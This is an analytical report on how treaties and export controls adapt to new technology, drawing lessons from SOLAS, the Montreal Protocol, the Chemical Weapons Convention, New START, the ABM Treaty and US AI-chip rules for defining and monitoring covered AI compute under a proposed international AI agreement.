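
Under shipping conventions, an amendment can take effect unless enough governments object. The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) of 1974 lets the IMO's Maritime Safety Committee, sitting with all the convention's parties, adopt amendments to the technical rules by a two-thirds majority. Governments then have two years to object, or a shorter period of at least one year if a two-thirds majority chooses one, according to the text on the legal database i-law. If too few object, the amendment counts as accepted and enters into force six months later, so the minimum from adoption to entry into force is about 18 months.

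An amendment fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. A successful amendment binds every government that does not object, which avoids the IAEA's problem with states that have no strong view and never respond.

SOLAS limits the procedure to technical matters. Under the convention, as reproduced in South Africa's *Merchant Shipping Act, 1951*, changes to the articles, or to the general chapter at the start of the annex, bind only the governments that accept them. Adapting the tonnage rule would also need some thought, because weighting objections by computing capacity would probably let the United States block any change alone.

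### Adjustments and amendments under the Montreal Protocol

Unlike most agreements, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a separate procedure for adjusting the limits on substances it already lists. Under Article 2(9), the parties first try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided that it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally enters into force six months after the UN notifies them. In 2007 the parties used this procedure to bring forward the phase-out of one family of chemicals, the HCFCs, by ten years.

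Adding a substance to the Montreal Protocol's lists falls under Article 2(10) and requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Industry had replaced many ozone-damaging chemicals with HFCs, which do not damage the ozone layer but trap a great deal of heat. In October 2016 in Kigali, the parties agreed to control HFCs. The Kigali Amendment entered into force in January 2019, after the required 20 ratifications, but the United States did not ratify it until October 2022.

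A government that joins the Montreal Protocol consents in advance to stricter limits on chemicals already listed, but not to limits on chemicals that nobody has yet listed. This makes sense for the government, because it can see which industry would bear the cost of a tighter limit, whereas an open power to add substances might one day affect any industry.

For AI, lowering a threshold from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP resembles an adjustment, and adding a new type of processor resembles the Kigali Amendment. But drafters can draw the line between the two routes elsewhere. The Additional Protocol allows the Board to add new items to its lists by the quick route, probably because a listing places so small a burden on a state. Mayhew stresses that the annexes, unlike control lists, oblige a state to report an item but do not restrict it. An AI agreement could separate the two duties in the same way.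 A governing body could add a new processor to the declaration list within a few months, while a limit on its use would take effect only after ratification.

### Reading the old words in a new way

Parties can sometimes extend an agreement without changing its text. Under Article 31(3) of the Vienna Convention, anyone interpreting a treaty must take into account later agreements between the parties about its meaning, and later practice that establishes such agreement. Parties can agree on a broader reading quickly if all are willing, but the wording limits how broad it can be, since Article 31 starts from the words' ordinary meaning.

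The IAEA's experience with early notice shows how weak this route is against an unwilling state. In a 2006 text, the IAEA called the modified Code 3.1 "the Board's interpretation" of the treaty duty, but the Board includes only 35 states, not all the parties, and each state still had to agree. Later practice, which Article 31(3) also covers, even counted against the agency, because its long acceptance of the 180-day rule held back the Legal Adviser in 2009.

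### An agreement that lists graphics processors

Suppose that an AI agreement requires its parties to declare any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, and that its annex defines the covered chips as graphics processors. A manufacturer then releases an accelerator that does the same arithmetic with light. Lowering the threshold, even to zero, would not bring the new chips under the agreement, because only graphics processors count towards it.

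Reinterpreting "graphics processor" to cover an optical device that has never rendered graphics would strain the term's ordinary meaning. Reinterpretation would work far better if the annex defined chips by what they can do. The IAEA's safeguards agreements use functional terms, which Goodman and Stern observe apply to any variant of nuclear technology, so the protocol's fixed lists are the exception.

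The remaining routes could all extend the agreement to cover the accelerator, though they differ in speed and in which parties they bind. All are slow compared with the hardware. Even in the four months that Article 16(b) takes after a vote, a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents could finish around a hundred runs of 10^24 FLOP. If the parties first learn of the accelerator when customers switch it on, they will always update the list too late. Notifying them while the chip is still being designed would give them time to change the list before the first delivery.

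| Route | Who decides | Whom it binds | Time | Result for the optical accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal amendment | All parties negotiate, each ratifies | Those that ratify | Years, sometimes decades | Covered, except in states that stay out |
| Change among some parties | The states concerned | Those states | As fast as they agree | Covered among them, and further if they control supply |
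| Separate instrument | Each state | Those that join | 11 months to draft the Additional Protocol; 47 states outside 28 years later | Covered, possibly with new inspection rights |
| Exchange of letters | Inspecting body and each state | Each state that replies | Weeks to more than 20 years | Covered state by state |
| Annex changed by a governing body | The body, on expert advice | All parties | 4 months after adoption | Covered everywhere, if the body acts |
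| Tacit acceptance | Two-thirds vote, unless enough states object | All except objectors | At least 18 months | Covered, except in states that object |
| Montreal adjustment | Consensus or a qualified majority | All parties | 6 months after notification | Not covered: it only changes limits on listed items |
| Montreal amendment | The parties adopt, each ratifies | Those that ratify | Just over 2 years for Kigali to take effect | Covered where ratified |
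| Reinterpretation | All parties together | All parties | Immediate once they agree | Doubtful, since the wording does not fit |

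## What happened when a weapon appeared that the treaty had not listed?

Updating a treaty's list takes months or years, and someone can use the new item in the meantime. The negotiators of three arms treaties expected this and wrote rules that also covered unlisted weapons. The rules differ in what a state may do with a new weapon while the other parties are still deciding how to treat it.

### Novichok and the Chemical Weapons Convention

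The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons by purpose. Under Article II of the OPCW's consolidated text of the *Chemical Weapons Convention*, every toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in a type and quantity consistent with that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, medicine, research, protection against chemical attack, and law enforcement. A toxic chemical is any chemical whose action on living things can kill, incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. The definition therefore also covers chemicals that have not been invented yet, if someone intends to poison people with them.

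The convention's three schedules list the chemicals that states must routinely declare and inspectors must check. They open with a statement that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", and the ban does not depend on them. Inspectors need the list because they could not visit every place that handles something poisonous.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's list was incomplete from the start. The Soviet Union had developed a group of nerve agents now known as Novichoks, and Western governments knew of them by the 1990s. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) explains that those governments kept the agents out of the negotiations because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and drawing attention to a new poison. An AI agreement could have the same problem if a government learned of a rival's secret chip by spying and kept quiet to protect its sources.

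On 4 March 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter with a Novichok in the English city of Salisbury. Both survived. In June a couple in nearby Amesbury found a perfume bottle containing the same agent, and one of them, Dawn Sturgess, died. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. OPCW laboratories confirmed the chemical's identity, and it was not on any of the treaty's schedules.

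The attack was illegal all the same. So was any stockpile behind it, because Article III requires each state to declare its chemical weapons within 30 days of joining, along with any site that it has used since 1946 mainly to develop them. Britain accused Russia of breaking this duty too. The missing entry affected only permitted work, such as making small amounts to test antidotes:

| Activity with the Salisbury agent | Before 7 June 2020 | Since 7 June 2020 |
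|---|---|---|
| Using it on people or stockpiling it as a weapon | Banned | Banned |
| Holding a stock made as a weapon | Declare and destroy | Declare and destroy |
| Making it for research on protection | Allowed, with no routine declaration | Allowed only at a declared site open to inspection |
| Making under 100 grams a year for medical or other research | Allowed, undeclared | Allowed, undeclared |
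| Sending it to another party for permitted work | Allowed without notice | Allowed after notice to the OPCW |

### How the schedules changed

An ordinary amendment to the convention fails if a single state votes against it. The schedules have a simpler procedure, which *Article XV* sets out in its fourth and fifth paragraphs:

1. Any party may propose a change. The OPCW's Director-General evaluates it within 60 days.
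2. The Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, makes a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal.
3. If the Council recommends the change and no party objects within another 90 days, the change is approved without a vote.
4. If any party objects, the full conference of the parties decides at its next session.
5. The change binds every party 180 days after the Director-General announces its approval, with no ratification.

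An unopposed change therefore takes about a year. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichoks on 16 October 2018. The Council recommended the addition by consensus on 14 January 2019, the last day allowed, although the OPCW's *Report of the Sixty-Second Meeting of the Executive Council* (2019) records that Russia dissociated itself. Russia had made a rival proposal with five elements, which the Council rejected in February because members could not agree that the fifth belonged in Schedule 1.

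Both decisions then met objections. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, reports that on 9 April Russia objected to the Western proposal and Burundi to the rejection of the Russian one. Russia dropped its fifth element in September, and on 27 November 2019 the conference adopted both proposals by consensus. They took effect on 7 June 2020, 600 days after the first proposal and 27 months after the attack. Without the objections the Western text would have been in force about eight months earlier. So the state accused of the poisoning could delay the listing but had no veto over it, and the delay won it a place for some of its own candidates. (These included two families of carbamates, nerve agents that the United States had researched during the Cold War.)

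The convention has no rule for laboratories already working with a newly listed chemical, so the OPCW's staff had to supply one in their *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020). A site already working with the chemical on 7 June could continue, and its government had until 2 October to declare it. A new site had to give the usual 180 days' notice. The staff considered requiring a 180-day pause for existing work at declared sites but decided against it.

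The new entries did not require states to declare sites that had closed before 7 June. Costanzi and Koblentz point to Shikhany, the Soviet research centre where, according to former Soviet chemists, the Novichoks originated. Russia announced the site's demolition a month after Britain's accusation. Article III should still have applied, since it goes back to 1946, but only a state that admits to a weapons programme will declare one. The schedules help because they require governments to report work they need not be ashamed of, and inspectors can then compare the reports with what they find.

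Another unlisted agent appeared in August 2020, about ten weeks after the new schedule took effect, when somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The OPCW found a nerve agent that combined features of two of the new entries but fell under neither. Entry 14 covers a family of molecules, while entry 15 names a single compound. In April 2020, Costanzi and Koblentz had warned that entry 15 left close relatives of its compound uncovered, and had urged the parties to add a related family that seems to match the Navalny agent. Kelle puts the number of possible structures in the two Western families at about 300 billion, not counting some variants. Broad entries cover more, but he concludes that no list will ever be complete.

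### New START and the "new kind" of weapon

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in April 2010, capped each side at 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers and 1,550 warheads. It covered land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), ballistic missiles on submarines, and heavy bombers. Unlike the chemical convention, it did not supplement its list with a ban by purpose. A new model within one of the listed categories was a "new type", while a strategic weapon outside them was a "new kind", and the two had very different rules.

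The treaty covered new types automatically. Article III, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), sets when weapons in each category began to count. A missile counted when it first left the factory, a silo when its door was first installed and closed, and a submarine's launchers when the submarine went into the water. Each side also had to show new types to the other's inspectors. This is close to declaration before use, and it worked because the drafters knew roughly what the next missile would look like.

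Article V gave a party only the right to raise the question of a new kind of weapon in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, a joint body that met to discuss the treaty. The commission had no duty to reach agreement, and the weapon's owner could deploy it while the talks went on. The commission also could not extend the limits by itself, because any change to substantive rights needed an amendment that both countries ratified. The Americans had their own reasons for keeping the clause weak, and said during the negotiations that they would not accept future non-nuclear weapons of strategic range as "new kinds" if they fell outside the treaty's definitions.

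In March 2018 Vladimir Putin presented several new weapons, including Avangard, a glider that a rocket carries to high altitude and releases to steer towards its target. Russia put Avangard on the RS-18, an old ICBM that the treaty listed as an existing type, so the missile counted as a deployed ICBM and the glider as a warhead. Russia showed the system to American inspectors in November 2019 and brought it into service the next month. Because the treaty already listed the missile, the two governments never had to settle whether a glider was a new kind of weapon.

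Three of the other weapons had no such rocket. Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo, Burevestnik is a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and Kinzhal is a ballistic missile carried by a fighter aircraft. Russia held that they did not fit the treaty's categories and that only an amendment could cover them. Russia had the stronger argument on the wording, and American officials hardly disputed it. *The New START Treaty* (Congressional Research Service, 2020) reports that two American officials told senators in May 2019 that Russia was developing new kinds of arms that would not count under the treaty.

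The right to raise a question was still useful, because it gave the United States a standing forum to ask about the new weapons and Russia could not rule the subject out. But to get more than an answer, an American negotiator had to offer something in return or threaten the treaty itself, for instance with withdrawal on three months' notice. The right also depended on the commission meeting. NATO complained in February 2023 that Russia was refusing to convene it, and later that month Russia suspended its participation in the treaty. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and began withholding its own data and notifications.

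New START expired on 5 February 2026, after the one extension that its text allowed. Putin had offered to keep to the numerical limits for another year if the United States did the same. On 6 February, the United States told the Conference on Disarmament, the UN's negotiating forum in Geneva, that the limits were over and that prolonging them would not have been in its interest even if it had been legal. Donald Trump wanted a better agreement, but none was ready. One reason the United States gave for not prolonging the limits was that a nuclear power, evidently Russia, was developing many systems that the treaty did not cover.

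### Lasers and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. These defences then consisted of interceptor missiles, their launchers and radars. Lasers and particle beams were already conceivable, and the negotiators dealt with them in a side text, Agreed Statement D. The statement, as published by the Federation of American Scientists, applies if either side creates systems "based on other physical principles" that could substitute for those components. Specific limits on such systems "would be subject to discussion" in the treaty's consultative commission and to agreement under its amendment clause.

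Article III of the treaty itself let each side deploy ABM systems only in the few places it described. Article V banned developing, testing or deploying ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Everyone agreed that a country could develop and test a laser at a fixed site on the ground, but people disagreed about lasers in orbit. The dispute became urgent after 1983, when Ronald Reagan started the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme for a shield against Soviet missiles.

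In October 1985 the Reagan administration announced that the ABM Treaty allowed the development and testing in space of weapons based on new technology. Supporters of this "broad" reading argued that the treaty defined an ABM system by the three components it listed in 1972, so Article V's ban did not apply to anything built on newer principles. They added that Statement D would be pointless if the treaty already covered future technology. *Weighing the Evidence*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, called the text ambiguous at best and the broad reading, if anything, the more reasonable. It also noted that the traditional reading prevented the United States from testing space-based interceptors under real conditions.

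Defenders of the traditional, "narrow" reading answered that the treaty defined an ABM system by its function, countering strategic missiles in flight, and mentioned the three components only as what such systems "currently" consisted of. On this reading, Article V banned space-based lasers outright. Statement D was still needed for fixed, land-based lasers, which Article V did not cover. A country could develop those but not deploy them until both sides had agreed on limits.

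The narrow reading fits the text better, though Statement D is badly drafted. The statement opens by saying that its purpose is to ensure that the parties fulfil their obligation not to deploy ABM systems except as Article III allows. That makes sense only if the obligation already covered systems that nobody had built. The main clause is confusing because it makes the *limits* subject to agreement. Read alone, it could suggest that without an agreement there were no limits.

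Reagan's administration kept its programme within the narrow reading while insisting that it did not have to. Senator Sam Nunn, who examined the records of the negotiations and the ratification, rejected the broad reading in 1987, and the Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow one in 1993. In a joint statement on shorter-range defences, Clinton and Boris Yeltsin were more explicit, saying that the two sides would not "develop, test, or deploy" space-based interceptors or substitutes based on other physical principles (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1997). The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002.

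### The default for a new AI chip

The optical accelerator from the previous section would fare very differently under these rules.

| Rule | What a state may do with an unlisted item during talks | Effect on the optical accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Permitted work, undeclared; use as a weapon stays banned | Banned training runs stay banned, but nobody has to declare the chips |
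| New START | Build and deploy it | Customers can use it without limit or declaration |
| ABM Treaty, narrow reading | Develop and test it at fixed land sites, but not deploy it | Laboratories can test samples, but data centres cannot install it |
| ABM Treaty, broad reading | Develop and test it anywhere | Developers can build large clusters and call them tests |

A limit in FLOP already works somewhat like the chemical ban, because it applies whatever hardware is used. A developer that exceeded 10^24 FLOP would break the MIRI draft's ban whether it used optical chips or Nvidia's. But if the optical chips were unlisted, inspectors would have no declared site to visit. If listing them took as long as listing the Novichoks, 10,000 H100-equivalents of these chips could perform about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in the meantime, as much as the largest known training run. Copying the OPCW's lenient treatment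 of existing work would also reward a buyer who installed the chips before the listing took effect.

New START's rule would work well for most new chips, since the next generation of graphics processors is only a new type. Each chip could count from when it left the factory. The same treaty would be the worst of the three for the accelerator, because the chips' owner would gain from every month of talks.

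Only the narrow ABM rule keeps the new item out of use until the parties agree. It would be hard to apply to AI, partly because testing is harder to separate from deployment. Firing a laser at a dummy missile does not defend a country, but a developer may test a large cluster by training a model on it, and the model remains afterward. The agreement would have to cap the size of a test, perhaps at 16 H100-equivalents, the threshold below which the MIRI draft does not cover clusters.

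Each party could also keep a rival's product off the market by withholding agreement. Laser defences had no commercial market in 1972, but chip companies have customers waiting, and a government would be reluctant to let a competitor decide when those customers got their orders. The chemical convention's silence rule suggests a way to weaken this veto. A new chip would stay out of data centres for a fixed period, say 90 days, while inspectors worked out how to count and monitor it. The inspectors' proposal would then take effect unless a party objected, and an objection would lead to a vote rather than block the proposal. The manufacturer would still lose a quarter's sales unless it declared the chip 90 days before it was ready to ship.

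## How can a rule say which chips are covered when the hardware keeps changing?

The wording of the list determines whether the optical accelerator starts out unlisted. Drafters can name products, set a performance threshold, cover any hardware that engineers could adapt to AI, or base coverage on who uses the hardware and where. The United States has used product names, thresholds and user restrictions in its export controls on AI chips since 2022, and manufacturers and buyers have found ways around each. The MIRI draft combines a threshold with a test of what the hardware could be used for.

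| Rule goes by | Example | What inspectors must know | How a new chip escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product name | American guidance on Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D | The model number | The maker releases a new model |
| Performance | American threshold for a chip's processing score | The chip's specifications | The maker trims the measured quality and keeps the rest |
| Possible use | MIRI draft's clause on repurposed hardware | What skilled engineers could do with the chip | The owner denies that it could train a model |
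| User or place | American licences for companies with headquarters in China | Who controls the customer | The customer buys through a subsidiary or rents |

Rules that list chips by name are the easiest to apply and the quickest to go out of date. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, warned companies everywhere against using three named Huawei chips. BIS presumed that the chips had needed an American licence and never received one, according to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025). BIS also used technical criteria, adding that other chips that met them could face the same presumption.

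A rule based on who uses a chip can cover chips that nobody has measured. Such a rule fits awkwardly into a treaty between equals, because no government would sign a text that singled out its own companies. The MIRI draft uses one only against states that have not joined, to which the parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips.

### Total processing performance

American regulators score chips by total processing performance, or TPP:

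TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, and AI arithmetic consists mostly of these operations. The formula multiplies by 2 because the multiplication and the addition count as separate operations. The bit length is the size of the numbers. An H100 performs 495 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. On 8-bit numbers it works twice as fast, but the bit length is halved, so the score is still 15,840. A manufacturer therefore cannot change this chip's score by quoting its speed in the other format.

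Scher and colleagues use the same measure in the MIRI draft, where one H100-equivalent is a TPP of 15,840. The measure omits memory, which they judge matters less in training than speed. It also omits the speed gains some chips get from skipping multiplications by zero, though manufacturers often include these gains in their advertising.

A TPP threshold can apply to a new graphics processor as soon as its maker publishes the specifications, but someone still has to check them. For certain chips bound for China, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test samples from every shipment before export. The exporter must also explain any change in a chip's specifications since its launch. An inspecting body could handle unfamiliar chips the same way.

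The optical accelerator might still not be covered. According to Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023), the American threshold applies to chips with "digital processing units". Many optical designs multiply by varying the brightness of light, a continuous quantity with no bit length. Regulators would have to assign a bit length, perhaps by finding a digital chip that trains the same model in the same time.

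The MIRI draft could miss optical accelerators because it treats AI chips as a subset of chips made with processes of 28 nanometres or finer. Optical parts are much larger than the smallest transistors, so a factory could make these accelerators with older equipment. Scher and colleagues cannot have intended this, since their commentary calls for monitoring any chips that could train or run AI once their combined capacity exceeds the limit.

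### The covered cluster in the MIRI draft

Under the MIRI draft, a set of chips is a covered cluster if its capacity exceeds 16 H100-equivalents, a total TPP of 253,440, and the chips either are in the same place, are in machines whose links total more than 25 gigabits per second, or work together over a network. Three servers with eight H100s each in one building qualify, but two do not because they come to exactly 16. Scher and colleagues also list a rack of 72 Nvidia chips sold as a unit, a group of 32 Google processors, and every supercomputer as covered clusters.

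The limit of 16 H100s is a compromise. Sixteen H100s would need two years to reach the size at which the draft bans training. A higher limit would shorten that time and make it easier to assemble a large run from many groups that each stayed under the limit. A lower limit would affect more private citizens and give inspectors more places to find. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues expect even 16 to be hard to enforce, but say the limit may have to drop to 8. They chose 25 gigabits per second because internet connections outside data centres are slower than that.

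The draft defines AI chips as circuits designed mainly for AI but adds that the term may include other hardware that can be "effectively repurposed". According to its commentary, no clear line separates AI chips from other chips. The repurposing test covers a weather-forecasting supercomputer that has never trained a language model, and it would have covered the first graphics processors that researchers used for AI. Its weakness is that a chip's status depends on software as well as hardware. If a programmer finds a way to train models efficiently on a chip that inspectors had dismissed, thousands of installed chips become AI chips at once. Nobody could have declared them as AI chips before use, so the agreement would need a separate deadline for declaring hardware whose status changes after installation.

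### Gaming cards, giant chips and scattered sites

Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, has a TPP of about 5,300, a third of an H100's, so about 48 of them reach the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. An internet café with 50 computers using these cards would be a covered cluster, because the draft counts chips in the same place even if they aren't connected. A wholesaler's pallet of unsold cards would be covered too. An annex could exempt shops and cafés, but exempting all gaming cards would be a mistake, because a developer could then buy them by the thousand. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics cards outside their analysis and do not settle whether such cards could be used to break an agreement.

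The opposite case is a processor so large that a single one exceeds the limit. Cerebras, an American company, makes chips out of whole silicon wafers, which other manufacturers cut into dozens of pieces. It advertises about 125,000 trillion operations per second for the model it released in 2024, or 126 H100-equivalents. Even if the comparable figure were a fifth of that, one chip would exceed the limit. A threshold on total capacity would cover such a chip, while a rule that counted chips would miss it. The drafters should still write "one or more chips", because the draft says "set" and somebody would dispute whether one chip is a set.

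The rule is harder to apply to chips in different buildings. Suppose a developer puts 16 H100s in each of ten buildings. If fast links join them, the 25-gigabit test applies. If the links are slow but the chips share a job, they still count as working together. The draft also forbids parties to split up existing clusters, or move chips between sites, to avoid the rules. The definition leaves little room for evasion on paper, but inspectors would see ten installations, each too small to need declaring on its own, and would need evidence that the chips were working together.

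The most extreme case is training spread over the internet. In ordinary training the chips exchange results constantly, but newer methods let each group of chips work alone for a while and then send a compressed update. In 2024 the American company Prime Intellect used such a method to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on up to 14 machines on three continents. Each machine had eight H100s, half the MIRI limit. The run used roughly 6 × 10^22 FLOP, six times the amount at which the draft requires approval.

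The same method at a larger scale would threaten the ban itself. A hundred groups of 16 H100s would cost about $50 million and, with no loss of efficiency, would reach 10^24 FLOP in a week. If slow connections wasted three-quarters of their capacity, they would need a month. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), an earlier MIRI report, accepts that inspectors may therefore have to monitor even fairly small data centres. It favours tracking the chips themselves, because sites that cooperate over a network can be anywhere. The later draft also restricts research on distributed training. This would slow further progress, but developers could still use methods that have already been published.

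### What better algorithms do to a fixed limit

Even a perfect definition would become less strict over time, because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold fall each year, an estimate from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. At that rate, if 16 chips are the most that inspectors can safely ignore today, the limit after *t* years must be 16 ÷ 3^*t* to have the same effect. Ho and colleagues were unsure of the rate, and their estimates range from a halving every 5 months to one every 14 months.

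| Years after signing | Slow progress (halving every 14 months) | Threefold each year | Fast progress (halving every 5 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | 8.8 | 5.3 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The figures are in H100-equivalents. On the middle estimate, the limit falls to a single H100 after two and a half years and to about two gaming cards after three. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. They mention cutting the limit from 16 to 8, which would make up for less than eight months of progress.

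The data behind this estimate end in 2023 and cover only the pre-training of language models, so they omit later gains from post-training. Progress is also uneven. According to the same study, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, alone cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2. An advance of that size would immediately lower the necessary limit from 16 to about 2. The parties would have time to see that steady progress was making their limit ineffective, but they might get no warning of a single breakthrough.

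Scher and colleagues propose banning research that would make training much more efficient. If the ban worked, the limit on clusters could stay where it was. Without a ban, the parties would soon have to either keep lowering the limit or accept that small unmonitored groups could build what only large ones could build before.

Whether that is acceptable depends on the agreement's purpose. Scher and colleagues want to keep anyone from reaching a dangerous level of capability, and that level does not rise when other developers advance. An agreement meant only to let governments watch the most powerful projects could keep a fixed limit for longer, or even raise it as those projects grew.

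### Export controls and the chips built to fit under them

BIS can change American export rules without a treaty partner's consent or ratification, and the law lets it skip public comment beforehand. It still took a year to correct its first threshold for AI chips.

The October 2022 rule required a licence to send a chip to China if the chip both scored at least 4,800 on a measure much like TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. It covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. Within about a month, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. It later offered the H800, an H100 with slower links. Both chips did AI arithmetic as fast as the originals. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, in a run that Scher and colleagues put at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the size at which their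 draft would ban training runs.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the test of link speed, so any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800 needed a licence, including the A800 and the H800. To stop buyers from combining many small chips, BIS also added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 needed a licence if its density was at least 5.92. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes a "gray zone" somewhat below these levels, where exporters might have to notify BIS before exporting. This gave regulators some warning of chips designed to fit under the thresholds.

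Companies had asked for more time to adjust to such rules. BIS replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile components, and it gave companies 30 days to adjust to most of the new provisions. The parties to an AI agreement would face the same risk of stockpiling each time they announced a new definition of covered chips, especially if chips installed before the deadline had easier terms.

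The 2023 revision did not account for memory bandwidth. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which the gray zone began for chips of its density. But it moved data in and out of memory faster than an H100, which matters a great deal for running finished models. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence, and in July it said it would grant the licences. In January 2026 BIS added memory bandwidth to a general rule that loosened the controls. It agreed to consider, case by case, exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, although its TPP is the same as the H100's. A government acting alone can loosen or tighten its threshold, but the parties to a treaty would want to make loosening harder than tightening.

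### From chips to the people who use them

Since November 2023 American rules have also required a licence to sell advanced chips to companies with headquarters in China, even for use elsewhere. BIS nearly undid this requirement by moving it into a broader regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025 and announcing that May that it would not enforce that regulation. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the resulting confusion in the industry. Quartz (2026), drawing on Reuters, reports concern that Chinese AI companies had obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. In May 2026 BIS stated that the requirement had applied all along.

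Chinese companies could also rent chips that they were not allowed to buy. In January 2025 the analyst Dylan Patel said on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was a top customer for computing power rented from Oracle and Google. BIS had advised for years that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer.

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 reverses that position for large amounts of AI computing. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies based in China or other listed countries access to more than 12 million TPP. This is about 760 H100s, or 47 times the MIRI limit. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how BIS closed several ways around it:

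- Data centres that share resources and balance their work as one system count together.
- If a data centre changes the use of chips it already has, and thereby passes the threshold for Chinese customers, it needs a licence even if it had no part in the original export.
- Data centres that were already supplying such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue.

A data centre also cannot avoid the rule by serving an intermediary that trains models for a Chinese company (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

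The new threshold still leaves a lot of computing uncovered. A company could rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected data centres, and each set could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 17 days. Computing used only for recommending products or content is exempt if the supplier reports it. The rule also depends on what suppliers know about their customers' customers, although BIS will presume the worst if a data centre refuses to provide the information. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the legal power to regulate computing services, since a bill that would have granted that power has not passed. A treaty could settle that question by requiring a cluster's operator to declare who uses it.

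American rules can also cover a new chip before it has a name or a score. Foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs, must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips unless they can show otherwise. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the November rule removed two of the ways to rebut this presumption for designers that are based in a country of concern or belong to a company based in one. These designers must now generally obtain approval. An AI agreement could apply the same presumption to every designer, so that a new chip would be covered from the day it left the factory until its maker proved that it should not be. The American presumption applies only to advanced manufacturing processes, so an optical accelerator made with an older process would again not be covered. Extending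 the presumption to older processes would bring in many more factories, most of which have nothing to do with AI.

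## How would new chips come under monitoring before they are switched on?

The American presumption covers a chip from the day a foundry makes it, but inspectors can monitor it only if they know where it went next. Most proposals for an AI agreement would therefore track each new chip from the factory to the data centre. Every company on the way would report what it received and what it passed on, so the chip would already be in the inspectors' records when its owner first switched it on.

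### From the wafer to the data centre

Scher and colleagues would monitor every stage of producing and delivering an AI chip. A chip factory, or fab, prints dozens of copies of a processor, called dies, onto a disc of silicon called a wafer. Other factories make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed the processor data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. A packaging plant joins each cut die to several stacks of HBM. Once the chip has passed its tests, a server maker builds it into a machine and ships it to a data centre.

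| Stage | What the record would hold | Who would report it | How chips could go missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Wafers started, working dies produced | Fab | The fab reports good dies as defective or runs an undeclared line |
| Memory | HBM stacks produced, and their buyers | Memory maker | A buyer diverts stacks to an undeclared packaging plant |
| Packaging | Dies and stacks received, serial numbers of finished chips | Packaging plant | Dies disappear on the way from the fab |
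| Testing | Speed of each chip, number of failures | Testing company | Staff sell chips that they recorded as failures |
| Sale | Serial numbers, buyer, destination | Server maker and buyer | A shell company buys the servers and resells them |
| Installation | Building, cluster and date | Data centre operator | The operator declares the chips and later moves them |

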